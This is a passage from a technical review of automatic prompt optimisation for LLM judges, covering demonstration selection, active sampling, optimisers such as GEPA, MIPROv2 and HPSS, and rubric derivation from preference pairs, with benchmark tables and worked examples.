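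It is also unclear which part of InstaJudge produced the gain. The toolkits' demonstrations were partly written by a language model, while InstaJudge used only human-labelled ones. None of the compared methods showed the judge eight human-labelled examples drawn at random, so the benefit could come from the matched distribution, the difficult cases or just the human labels.

The method made the judge worse at deciding whether retrieved documents were sufficient to answer a question. Its correlation with human judgements on this criterion fell from 0.395 to 0.349 with DSPy and from 0.296 to 0.278 with AdalFlow. Jang and Silavong blame the length of the inputs, which averaged 6,100 tokens. Eight demonstrations of that size add almost 49,000 tokens to every prompt. The printed instructions for this criterion are also inconsistent about whether the top score is 3 or 4, which may have contributed.

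They then tried JudgeBench, using the pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a fifth of the data for training and four demonstrations in the prompt:

| Subject | Training pairs | Test pairs | Zero-shot accuracy | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 30 | 124 | 0.361 | 0.565 |
| Reasoning | 10 | 41 | 0.600 | 0.636 |
| Mathematics | 6 | 28 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| Coding | 6 | 25 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

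Jang and Silavong conclude that the method needs enough training examples. That is plausible, since six examples offer little to choose from. But the subjects also differ in other ways, and the smaller test sets cannot show a modest gain. The improvement on knowledge questions is surprising, because four examples can hardly teach a judge the facts it needs for 124 others. The judge started well below 50%, so the demonstrations may have corrected a bias, such as a preference for one position, rather than a lack of knowledge.

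GPT-4o is not a small model, so these results show that the method can work, but not whether a small judge would gain as much.

### Searching over subsets

InstaJudge ranks sets of labelled examples by how badly the judge does on them, without testing them in the prompt. A search puts each candidate set into the prompt, runs the judge on other labelled examples and measures its agreement with the labels. With 32 labelled examples and room for up to 16 in the prompt, there are, even ignoring order, about 2.4 billion possible sets, which is too many to try. Kleinkop and colleagues tried two methods that test only a few dozen.

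Simulated annealing starts with one set and repeatedly adds, removes or replaces a single example. It keeps every change that lowers the error. So as not to get stuck, it sometimes also keeps a change that raises the error by $\Delta$, under the standard rule with probability

$$P(\text{accept}) = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where the temperature $T$ falls as the search goes on. Kleinkop and colleagues started at 1.36 with a cooling rate of 0.66 and ran 32 steps. If $T$ shrinks by that factor at every step, the search accepts a set that is worse by 0.1 scale points 93% of the time at the start and less than 1% of the time after ten steps. From then on it accepts almost nothing but improvements. Each set was scored on only eight examples, so changing one verdict by one point moves the mean error by 0.125. Many of the differences that guide the search will therefore be luck.

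The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator divides all earlier trials into a better and a worse group by their results, then estimates how likely each example is to appear in each group. In its standard form, it then tries a set $s$ with a high ratio $l(s)/g(s)$, where $l$ is the set's estimated probability in the better group and $g$ in the worse. If example 7 appears often in good sets and rarely in bad ones, later trials will usually include it. The larger of two settings allowed 32 trials on 16 examples each, or about 512 judge calls per optimisation. The smaller one chose from 13 examples and allowed nine trials, or about 144 calls.

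Kleinkop and colleagues ran the larger version on Gemma 4 26B, an open model within the range of small judges. Over streams of 500 chatbot turns, it cut the median error by 36% to 39% compared with the initial prompt. They ran the smaller version on GPT-5.4-nano, a cheap model, and it cut the error by only 7% to 9%. Because the model and the size of the search both changed, the comparison does not show that Gemma benefits more from examples. On Gemma, rewriting only the rubric cut the median error by 14% to 34%. SIMBA, an optimiser that adds written rules as well as demonstrations, cut it by 20% to 41% in a small version and by 36% to 49% in a larger one. After a first screening, they kept six configurations for each judge, none of which used simulated annealing.

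The initial prompt was also easy to improve on. It told the judge to score each response "relative to the others", although the judge saw only one response at a time. Demonstrations with absolute scores would help correct this mistake, and a better initial prompt would have left less room for improvement.

### Active sampling

The methods so far assume that the labels already exist. Active sampling helps a team with plenty of unlabelled outputs decide which ones to show the annotators. *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization* (Zhen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method, developed at Samsung for judging a health-coaching chatbot, where the annotators are expensive experts.

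In each round, the judge first scores every unlabelled item at four temperature settings (which control randomness) and on five paraphrases. The variance over the temperatures plus the variance over the paraphrases gives the item's uncertainty $U(x)$. The method also groups the items by content into five clusters. It then gives each item a weight $w_x$ between 0 and 1 by solving

$$\max_w \;\; \lambda \sum_x w_x U(x) + (1-\lambda) H(w)$$

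Here $H$ is the entropy of the selection over the clusters, which is highest when the clusters are equally represented, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between uncertainty and variety. The weights can sum to at most the number of labels allowed for the round, and further constraints require some items from every cluster. Allowing fractional weights makes the problem convex and so easy to solve. The annotators label the items with the largest weights.

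A call to a language model compares the new labels with the judge's scores and describes what is wrong with the prompt. A second call to the same model rewrites the prompt, without using the new labels as demonstrations. The next round measures uncertainty with the new prompt.

Zhen and colleagues tested this on their own data and on SummEval. They report that the method greatly reduced the squared error within five rounds, after labelling 16% of the training items. Random sampling and a method that picks representative items needed 32% to 50% to reach a similar error. On SummEval, a 60% training split of the 1,600 summaries is 960 items, so active sampling needed roughly 155 labels and the other methods 305 to 480. Active sampling therefore needed half to two thirds fewer labels, but still several times more than the few dozen that many teams have. With more labels the methods converged,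 and in some runs the error rose again in later rounds. Zhen and colleagues attribute this rise to overfitting and stop early.

The fast start may be partly due to an easily fixed flaw in the prompt. The study's sample prompt for SummEval uses a 0 to 5 scale, whereas the human scores run from 1 to 5. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3 70B, so this study does not cover small models either.

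Scoring each item nine times takes more than 8,600 judge calls in the first round on SummEval, which is practical with a small judge on one's own hardware. A team could also use the resulting labels as demonstrations, and items on which the judge's scores vary are likely to lie near a score boundary. But these items are harder than average and don't represent the data, so the team needs a separate random sample to measure agreement.

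### Demonstrations on small judges

Besides the results for Fanar and Gemma, the most detailed test of a small judge comes from Wen and colleagues. Their optimiser varied eight features of the prompt at once, including the number of demonstrations, on 18 criteria from five datasets. For each number they estimated how far it raised or lowered the rank correlation with people, relative to the average choice. In hundredths of a correlation, the estimates were:

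| Demonstrations | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| 3 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| 5 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| 10 | −1.4 | +1.5 |

Ten examples worked best for GPT-4o-mini and worst for Qwen2.5-14B, which did about as well with none as with three. These are averages, and results differed widely between tasks. The standard deviation across the criteria was about 0.03, larger than most of the effects.

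In a simpler comparison, Wen and colleagues added human-scored examples to an existing hand-written prompt and combined 20 runs per item. Averaged over the five datasets, the correlation rose from 0.459 to 0.470 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.487 to 0.499 for GPT-4o-mini. Both gains were small and nearly equal, and the small judge, Qwen2.5-14B, got worse on two of the five datasets.

Demonstrations can also make a judge worse. Adding five lowered Qwen3-8B's average score on preference pairs from 81.84 to 79.32. Demonstrations lengthen the prompt, and small models often gain little from longer prompts. The large improvements, for Fanar and Gemma, came where the judge was far too lenient or the first prompt was faulty. For a small judge, a search should therefore also try the prompt with no demonstrations and with two or three.

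## Rewriting the scoring instructions by automatic search

An instruction states a scoring rule directly, whereas a demonstration shows how a person scored one item and the judge has to infer the rule. An instruction therefore also covers items that resemble none of the examples, and it usually takes up less of the prompt. Instructions are hard to write, because a team with 40 labelled answers often can't say exactly what its annotators reward. Most optimisers have a language model draft the instructions, while others choose from a fixed set of settings.

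### From guessing instructions to reading errors

APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer, 2022) uses a language model to generate many instructions that could have produced the correct outputs for a few example inputs. It then tests each instruction on labelled data and keeps the best.

OPRO, introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), adds a record of earlier prompts and their scores. It gives the optimiser model this list, asks for a better prompt, tests it, adds it to the list and repeats. The best prompts it found beat hand-written ones by up to 8% on school mathematics and by up to 50% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The optimiser model receives each prompt's score, but not the mistakes behind it.

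ProTeGi (2023), also called APO, does show it the mistakes. The optimiser model reads a batch of wrong outputs, writes a criticism of the prompt and then edits the prompt to meet the criticism. *When Large Language Model Meets Optimization* (2024), a survey, compares this with gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network by small steps that reduce its error. TextGrad (2024) extends the idea to systems with several components and passes written criticism back from the final output to each of them. Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the step that these methods share as

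$$p' = \text{Update}\big(p, \{(x_i, y_i, \hat{y}_i)\}_{i \in B}\big)$$

where $B$ is a batch of items that the judge got wrong, $y_i$ is the human label and $\hat{y}_i$ the judge's verdict. "Update" is simply a call to a language model. Nothing guarantees that $p'$ is better than $p$, so the optimiser has to test it on labelled examples.

Researchers still use this loop. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) runs it for three rounds on 100 to 300 labelled examples, using half of them to find failures and the other half to choose among the revised prompts.

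Pan and colleagues compared these optimisers on real judging tasks, with OpenAI's o3 as the optimiser model. The judges scored images for safety, naturalness, match with a caption and appeal to people. The optimisers ran for at most five rounds and saw at most ten errors at a time. The table gives the plain mean of the F1 scores on the four datasets:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
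| Initial prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| ProTeGi | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| OPRO | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| TextGrad | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| BLPO | 0.52 | 0.54 |

BLPO, the paper's own method, describes the images in words for the optimiser model, because o3 wrote worse prompts when it was given many images at once. It also tunes the prompt that requests those descriptions. Every method raised the mean, but TextGrad beat OPRO on one judge and lost to it on the other. Individual results varied more. For example, ProTeGi lowered Scout's F1 on naturalness from 0.16 to 0.06. Given these differences, a team can't pick an optimiser from a published ranking and should try at least two on its own labels.

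### MIPROv2

MIPROv2 writes all its candidates first and then searches for the best combination. It comes with the DSPy toolkit, and companies such as Dropbox have used it on their judges. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, describe the underlying method, MIPRO. For a judge it works like this:

1. Run the judge on labelled items and keep the runs in which its verdict matches the human one. Each becomes a possible demonstration, complete with the judge's reasoning. Group them into several sets.
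2. Give the optimiser model a summary of the data, a description of the program and some of the successful runs, and ask it for several instructions.
3. Try pairs of one instruction and one demonstration set, each on a small random batch. The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, the same method that Kleinkop and colleagues used to choose demonstrations, favours choices that have done well so far.
4. At intervals, run the pair with the best average on all the labelled examples. Return the pair with the best full score.

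DSPy's most thorough setting produces 18 instructions and 18 demonstration sets, which makes 324 pairs for a single prompt. The estimator learns from related pairs, so it doesn't have to try them all. However, it can only choose among the existing instructions, so it can't add a scoring rule that all 18 miss.

The first step keeps only items that the judge already gets right, so the demonstrations tend to be easy, whereas InstaJudge favours hard cases. Using a stronger model for this step avoids the problem, and Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used GPT-4o for it on their harder tasks.

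Their main experiments had GPT-3.5 write instructions for Llama-3-8B, a small model, on seven tasks with up to 500 training examples each. None was a judging task, but four of them show when instructions matter (test scores in per cent):

| Task | Unoptimised | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with conditional format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
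| Logic puzzles with nested negation | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Classifying flowers, with a misspelt prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Diagnosing heart disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

In the first task, the required answer format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place, and the initial prompt stated these rules. A few demonstrations could not cover every case, so better instructions helped more. In the heart disease task, the initial prompt gave no diagnostic criteria, and GPT-3.5 couldn't infer them from the data. New instructions did not raise the score, while demonstrations tripled it. Many scoring policies have both problems, because their rules are conditional and unwritten. A team that knows some of its rules should therefore put them in the initial prompt rather than rely on the optimiser to discover them.

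### GEPA

GEPA keeps rewriting as it learns. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, split the labelled examples into a feedback set, from which the optimiser model learns, and a selection set, which decides which prompts stay in the pool. Each round has five steps:

1. Draw a prompt from the pool.
2. Run the judge with it on a small batch from the feedback set, three items in the published experiments. Record each verdict with its reasoning, its agreement score and any written feedback.
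3. Show all this to the optimiser model and ask for a revised instruction.
4. Run the judge with the revised prompt on the same batch. Discard the revision unless the score rises.
5. Score an accepted revision on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

To choose a parent in step 1, GEPA first keeps every prompt that is best, or tied for best, on at least one item in the selection set. It then removes any prompt that another dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every item and better on at least one. It draws the parent from the remaining prompts, each with a probability proportional to the number of items on which it leads. GEPA selects parents this way because a search that always draws the best prompt overall tends to get stuck refining one idea. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest mean on the selection set.

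#### One round with four labelled answers

Suppose a shop grades its support assistant's answers to refund questions from 1 to 3. An exact match with the human score counts 1, a miss by one point 0.5 and a miss by two points 0. The pool holds two prompts. The seed prompt reads "Rate the answer from 1 (bad) to 3 (good)". A strict prompt from an earlier round adds that the judge should give the lower score when in doubt. To keep the example small, the same four answers serve as feedback set and selection set. GEPA draws the seed prompt, with answers A, B and C as the batch:

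| Answer | Human | Judge | Agreement | Annotator's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right amount, right deadline | 3 | 3 | 1 | Correct and complete |
| B: "please call our hotline" | 1 | 3 | 0 | Sending people elsewhere counts as no answer |
| C: right amount, no deadline | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | Correct, but the customer needs the deadline |

The optimiser model reads the table and writes a new instruction:

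```
Rate the answer from 1 to 3.
1 = it sends the customer elsewhere instead of answering.
2 = it answers correctly but leaves out the deadline.
3 = it is correct and complete.
```

With this prompt the judge gives A a 3, B a 1 and C a 2. Total agreement on the batch rises from 1.5 to 3, so GEPA accepts the revision and scores it on all four answers. Answer D looks complete but states the wrong deadline, and the annotator gave it a 1.

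| Prompt | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Revised | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

GEPA drops the seed prompt, which ties for best on A, because the revised prompt dominates it. It keeps the strict prompt, despite a lower mean than the revised prompt's, because only the strict prompt gets D right. The revised prompt is best on three answers and the strict prompt on one, so GEPA will choose the revised prompt as the next parent with probability 3/4 and the strict prompt with probability 1/4. If the search stopped here, GEPA would return the revised prompt.

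The strict prompt may have been selected by luck. It lowers every score, so the judge could have given D a low score without detecting the wrong deadline. Some prompts of this kind will pass selection when the selection set has only a few dozen items. A later batch might include D with the note "the deadline is 30 days, not 14". The optimiser model could then write the right deadline into the prompt, which would help the judge check the deadline in every answer that mentions it, but would not help it check any other fact.

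The notes matter a lot in this example, because with only the scores the optimiser model would have to guess why B deserved a 1. Agrawal and colleagues point out that GEPA can use graders' written explanations in this way, so it is worth asking annotators for a one-line reason with each label.

The search takes a modest number of model calls. A rejected revision takes six judge calls and one call to the optimiser model. With 20 items in the selection set, an accepted revision takes 26 judge calls. Thirty rounds, with half the revisions accepted, take 500 judge calls, including the first scoring of the seed prompt.

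### GEPA's published results

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks: answering questions from several documents, following precise instructions, finding evidence for claims, protecting private data in queries, and two sets of mathematics problems. These are mostly not judging tasks. The closest is the search for evidence, and its score depends on the documents the system finds, not on a verdict. The average scores for Qwen3-8B were:

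| Method | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 45.2 | – |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 2.6 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | 3.7 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 9.6 |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. It used 24,000 runs per task, and GEPA is often quoted as needing up to 35 times fewer. That figure comes from the instruction-following task, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. But GEPA only raised the score on that task from 36.9 to 38.6, while GRPO lowered it to 35.9. In total, GEPA used an average of 3,936 runs per task, about a sixth as many as GRPO, and most of them were for scoring candidates on the selection set. GRPO scored higher than GEPA on one of the two mathematics sets.

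The rule for choosing which prompt to revise seems to matter. On four of the tasks, GEPA gained 12.4 points with its own rule, 6.1 when it always revised the best prompt, as TextGrad does, and 5.1 when it kept a pool of the top four, as ProTeGi does. GEPA also beat MIPROv2 on every task without demonstrations. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had earlier found demonstrations more valuable than instructions on most tasks. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the change partly to newer models, which follow instructions better.

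Prompts that GEPA evolved on Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points, from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 mini itself raised it by 12.2 points. Half of the total gain from the Qwen3-8B prompts came from one task, question answering, where the score rose from 38.0 to 65.7. Their median gain across tasks was just under 6 points.

These tasks were easier to optimise than a typical judge because GEPA had between 90 and 450 labelled examples per task and detailed feedback. In the search for evidence, for example, the feedback listed the documents that the system had missed, whereas a judge's labels are usually just numbers.

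Ringe (2026), in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, gives a test closer to judging. Four models decided whether sentences from German constitutional court rulings met seven legal criteria. For five of the criteria, GEPA had 40 labelled examples to learn from and 40 for selection, and for the other two it had 80 of each. It started from careful prompts by a legal expert. The mean F1 scores were:

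| Model | Expert prompt | GEPA prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.5 | 70.4 |

Ringe concludes that GEPA did not systematically improve on the expert. Scores on single criteria changed a lot, some up and some down. For arguments from the context of a statute, MiniMax M3 rose from 55.6 to 70.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 63.5 to 47.9. The test sets for such criteria had only 30 positive examples, so part of this is chance. Ringe also used GEPA's lightest setting and had it maximise accuracy, although the table reports F1. Still, an expert's prompt leaves much less room for improvement than the one-line prompts that many optimisation studies start from.

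### SIMBA

SIMBA (stochastic introspective mini-batch ascent), another DSPy optimiser, runs the judge several times on each item in a batch, using different prompts from its pool and some randomness. It then picks the items whose best and worst runs differ most in score. For each of these, it either adds the best run to a prompt as a demonstration, or shows a model the best and worst runs side by side, asks it for a rule that would have led to the better one, and adds that rule to the prompt. SIMBA tests the new prompts on the batch and puts them in the pool, where prompts with higher scores are more likely to be used as starting points.

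SIMBA suits a judge that reaches the right verdict only some of the time. If every run on an item gives the same wrong score, SIMBA has no good run to learn from, so a scoring rule that the judge never follows by chance will be hard for it to find. GEPA can learn such a rule from an annotator's note. SIMBA also keeps adding to the prompt, which is a drawback for small judges that perform worse with long prompts. Even so, it did well on Gemma 4 26B in the study by Kleinkop and colleagues.

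### Searching a fixed menu of settings

An optimiser can also treat the prompt as a set of choices instead of rewriting it freely. HPSS, a method from Wen and colleagues, varies eight of them: the scoring scale (five options), the number of demonstrations (four), the source of the criteria (three), the use of a reference answer that the judge writes itself (three), the position of the explanation (three), whether the judge first writes evaluation steps (two), whether it writes criteria for each item (two), and the order of the prompt's parts (six). Together they allow 12,960 prompts.

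HPSS tests only 71 of these. It starts from a widely used hand-written prompt and changes one setting at a time, which takes 21 tests. This gives a first estimate of each setting's advantage over an average choice for the same factor. In the remaining tests, HPSS usually changes one setting of a good prompt, and the choice depends on

$$B = A_{new} - A_{current} + \lambda\sqrt{\ln t / M_{new}}$$

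Here $A$ is the estimated advantage, $t$ the number of steps so far and $M_{new}$ the number of times the new setting has come up. A higher $B$ makes a change more likely. The last term favours settings that HPSS has rarely tried, in case the first estimate was wrong. At other times HPSS jumps to the untested prompt with the highest sum of advantages.

Each test updates the estimate. Suppose a prompt with a 1–5 scale has a correlation of 0.50 and that scale's estimated advantage is 0. Changing to a 1–10 scale gives 0.53, so the new scale's advantage in this test is 0.03. If the only earlier test of the 1–10 scale gave 0.01, its new estimate is the average of the two, 0.02. HPSS then shifts the estimates for all five scales so that they sum to zero.

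Averaged over the five datasets, the rank correlations with human scores were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| APE | 0.442 | 0.452 |
| OPRO | 0.462 | 0.488 |
| Random changes, keeping the best | 0.467 | 0.495 |
| HPSS | 0.508 | 0.537 |

Simple random changes achieved about two thirds of HPSS's gain, so a good set of options matters more than the search method. Wen and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-14B with a tuned prompt clearly beat the 72-billion-parameter version with a hand-written one. They used half of each dataset for the search, far more labels than most teams have. With about 100 labels per dataset, the results were slightly lower but still better than with hand-written prompts. A search for one criterion took about 40 minutes on four H100 graphics processors.

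For Qwen2.5-14B, a 1–10 scale worked best on average and a 1–3 scale worst. Asking the judge to write its own reference answer or its own criteria for each item lowered the correlation, and asking for an explanation before the score made almost no difference. The best settings varied widely between tasks, which is a reason to search rather than copy someone else's best prompt.

Salinas and colleagues searched their 4,480 judges by successive halving, which tests weak candidates on less data. They ran all the judges on 400 human-labelled comparisons, the best 1,200 on 1,200 comparisons and the best 400 on 3,548. At each stage they ranked the judges by both agreement with the human labels and price. The search cost about 2,000 dollars and took under a third of the verdicts needed to test every judge on all 3,548 comparisons.

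The best output format for both small and large judges was a score from 0 to 10 for each of the two answers. Small judges were more sensitive to the format, and a demonstration tended to confuse them. Asking the judge for an explanation, or for its own answer to the question, lowered its agreement with people. Prompts that worked well for one small model tended to work well for the others, but different prompts worked best for the large models. A team with a small judge therefore shouldn't assume that a prompt tuned on a large model will work for it too. Salinas and colleagues warn that reasoning models may behave differently.

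Their gain over an ordinary prompt seems small. The best judge with fewer than 10 billion parameters agreed with people on 45% of the test comparisons, where random choice would give 33%. Qwen2.5-7B with the study's default prompt had also reached 45%, on another sample of the same data. The default may already have been a good prompt. On a different test set, the small judge agreed with people 67% of the time, level with GPT-4.

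### Snowflake's failed first attempts

Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* reports that the standard optimisers in DSPy and TextGrad failed to improve the company's judges, which ran on GPT-4o and checked systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. DSPy's demonstrations didn't seem to generalise to new inputs. TextGrad's criticisms contradicted one another from batch to batch, and it was unclear what measure of error to give it.

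Snowflake then looked at the errors before running the optimiser. The judge for groundedness, which checks whether the source supports a statement, was too lenient. For the verdict "supported", its recall was 0.88 but its precision only 0.62. Out of 11 datasets, Snowflake picked a large one with especially low precision, so that most errors were false approvals. It also had GPT-4o write an error measure that penalised false approvals more heavily. After 15 rounds, TextGrad had added two instructions to the prompt, one to give high scores only when there was clear supporting evidence and one to consider indirect evidence.

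On a held-out set of 11,000 examples, precision rose from 0.62 to 0.78, while recall fell from 0.88 to 0.85. False approvals dropped from 2,504 to 1,088. The method did not work well when Snowflake optimised on the whole benchmark or a random sample instead.

The gains on two other judges were smaller, with F1 rising from 0.62 to 0.64 for the relevance of retrieved passages and from 0.75 to 0.79 for the relevance of answers. These gains are also less certain, because Snowflake measured them on data that included the examples used for tuning. The passage judge had also been too lenient, but TextGrad added an instruction not to reject relevant passages. This should have made the judge even more lenient, but precision rose and recall fell. An edit can evidently help for reasons that have little to do with its wording, so reading the new prompt can't replace testing it.

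Snowflake trained on up to a few hundred examples. A team with 40 labels can't pick out a large subset, but it can still count false approvals and false rejections and choose an error measure that targets whichever is more common.

### Who writes the prompt

When a large model writes the prompt for a small judge, the judge may improve because the large model learned the scoring policy from the labels, or because it added its own knowledge of the subject. GEPA's standard prompt encourages the optimiser model to do the second, since it includes a request for "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task". If the large model's knowledge explains the gain, a team needs access to that model to get the same gain, and has to send it labelled data that the team may have wanted to keep in house. A team that only wants a better judge may not mind. Pan and colleagues had o3 write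 for a 32-billion-parameter judge, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Neither can the results of the MIPRO experiments, where GPT-3.5 wrote prompts for Llama-3-8B.

Small models were poor optimisers in early tests. Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, had models optimise their own prompts for school mathematics and compared the results with the stock phrase "Let's think step by step":

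| Model | Stock phrase | Own OPRO prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.3% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 39.4% | 28.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3% | 76.9% |

Llama-2-70B did worst, and its chosen prompt was "The correlation is present", so size alone does not explain the failures. Rewording the request to the optimiser model moved Llama-2-13B's result between 10% and 31%. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) is more favourable about models of the same generation. Mistral 7B struggled to optimise its own prompt there too, but Llama-2 13B and 70B did well enough that the paper recommends automatic optimisation over hand-tuning for models above 7 billion parameters.

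Larger optimiser models also have weaknesses. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that optimisers often misidentified the cause of an error and relied on prior knowledge instead. Even when the diagnosis was reasonable, the target model often didn't respond to the new prompt as intended. In Ringe's study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the prompts for all four models. Its prompts raised the scores of two models, lowered the score of a third and left DeepSeek's own score unchanged.

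Newer small models can do more. Agrawal and colleagues say the prompts they moved to GPT-4.1 mini were optimised both for and using Qwen3-8B, which means the small model also wrote them. On that reading, Qwen3-8B raised its own average by 9.6 points without help from a larger model. The detailed feedback will have made this easier, and the tasks did not involve judging.

HPSS provides the clearest evidence on judging itself, because it has no optimiser model and any criteria in its prompts come from people or from the judge. Qwen2.5-14B's rise from 0.387 to 0.508 therefore can't be due to a larger model's knowledge. For rewritten instructions, a direct test would give the same small judge three prompts: one it wrote itself from the labels, one a large model wrote from the same labels, and one the large model wrote from the task description alone. If the large model's two prompts worked equally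 well, the gain would have come from its knowledge and not from the labels. None of these studies makes that comparison for a small judge.

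## Deriving a scoring rubric from preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label showing which one a person preferred. Annotators can label pairs quickly because they don't have to apply a scale. But a preference comes without a reason, so it gives an optimiser less information than scores and notes would. Auto-Rubric, a method that Xie and colleagues published in October 2025, uses a language model to propose possible reasons for the preferences. It tests these against the labels and condenses the results into a single rubric, which the judge applies to every item.

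### From single pairs to one rubric

The method has five steps:

1. The model reads a prompt, both responses and the human preference, and proposes criteria that would put the preferred response first.
2. It judges the pair by these criteria, this time without the preference in front of it.
3. If it picks the wrong response, it gets the failed criteria back with feedback and writes new ones, for up to ten rounds.
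4. After every ten pairs, a greedy search goes through the new criteria and those kept so far, and retains a small, varied set.
5. When further pairs add no more variety, the model sorts the set under at most five headings, each with a few concrete checks.

Qwen3-32B does all the writing and checking. When the judge is Qwen3-8B, its rubric therefore comes from a model four times its size.

On HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, the first proposed criteria recovered the annotator's choice for 86.1% of the pairs, and revision raised this to 95.8%. These figures are weak evidence of performance on new pairs, because the model knew the preference when it wrote the criteria and could tailor them to the pair. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses a similar propose-and-check step for multimodal output, with five candidate rubrics per labelled pair.

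The pool of criteria soon fills up with different wordings of the same idea, such as "be clear" and "write clearly". To thin it out, the method turns each criterion into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with a similar meaning. It then looks for the set $R$ with the highest coding rate:

$$C(R) = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\, E_R^\top E_R\right)$$

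The columns of $E_R$ are the embeddings, so $E_R^\top E_R$ gives the similarity between each pair of criteria. $|R|$ is the number of criteria, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\varepsilon$, here 0.5, sets how coarse the measure is. The determinant reflects the volume the vectors span, which is large when they point in different directions and small when they nearly coincide.

If all vectors have length 1 and logarithms are natural, a single criterion has a rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises the rate to 1.10, while adding a near-copy with a similarity of 0.9 raises it only to 0.88. If the set already holds two unrelated criteria, adding an exact copy of one lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07, because the formula divides by the size of the set.

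Comparing all possible sets would take far too long, so a greedy search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the criterion that raises the rate most. The whole process stops when two batches in a row each add less than 0.002. On HelpSteer3 the gain turned negative at the sixth batch, and the method stopped after the seventh, having used 70 pairs, or 1.5% of the data.

The coding rate doesn't use the labels, so it rewards variety whether or not a criterion is right. An odd criterion that happens to fit one pair would score well because nothing else in the pool resembles it. Only the check in the second step and the merging in the last step can keep such criteria out of the final rubric.

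The five headings from HelpSteer3 are:

- factual accuracy and consistency with the context;
- strict compliance with the user's requirements;
- clarity and structure;
- complete and coherent coverage;
- fidelity to the tone, characters and setting of the conversation.

Under the first heading, for example, the judge has to verify names, numbers and dates. Clarity matters most by Xie and colleagues' own measure, since removing that heading lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and removing any other lowered it by 3.7 to 4.8. No heading was reliable alone. When the judgment under a single heading favoured one response, it matched the label 59% to 68% of the time.

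### What each step adds

To find out which steps matter, Xie and colleagues changed one at a time, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two of their four benchmarks:

| Rubric | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.55 | 85.67 |
| Criteria proposed once, never revised | 79.84 | 86.07 |
| Criteria revised without checking the label | 81.98 | 85.79 |
| Random selection in place of the coding rate | 79.11 | 86.80 |
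| Flat list without headings | 81.14 | 87.41 |
| Full method | 82.27 | 88.11 |

Every version beats having no rubric, and even randomly selected criteria achieve about half of the full gain on both benchmarks. Checking the criteria against the label adds 2.3 points on RM-Bench but only 0.3 on RewardBench 2. In five complete runs on different preference pairs, the standard deviation on RewardBench 2 was 0.35, so the 0.3-point gain could easily be due to chance.

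The experiment didn't test a rubric that Qwen3-32B wrote without labels, so it can't separate the effect of the 70 preferences from the effect of the model's own knowledge.

### Results for Qwen3-8B

The main results cover the benchmarks RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Small judges gain most on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In every domain except the last, the judge has to find the one good response among four, so guessing would score 25%. RM-Bench tests whether a judge prefers the better content when the worse response has the more attractive style. RewardBench is an older and easier collection of pairs.

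| Judge | Average | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, plain prompt | 81.84 | 92.93 | 74.37 | 86.90 | 73.14 |
| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench prompt | 81.99 | 92.56 | 73.40 | 84.84 | 77.14 |
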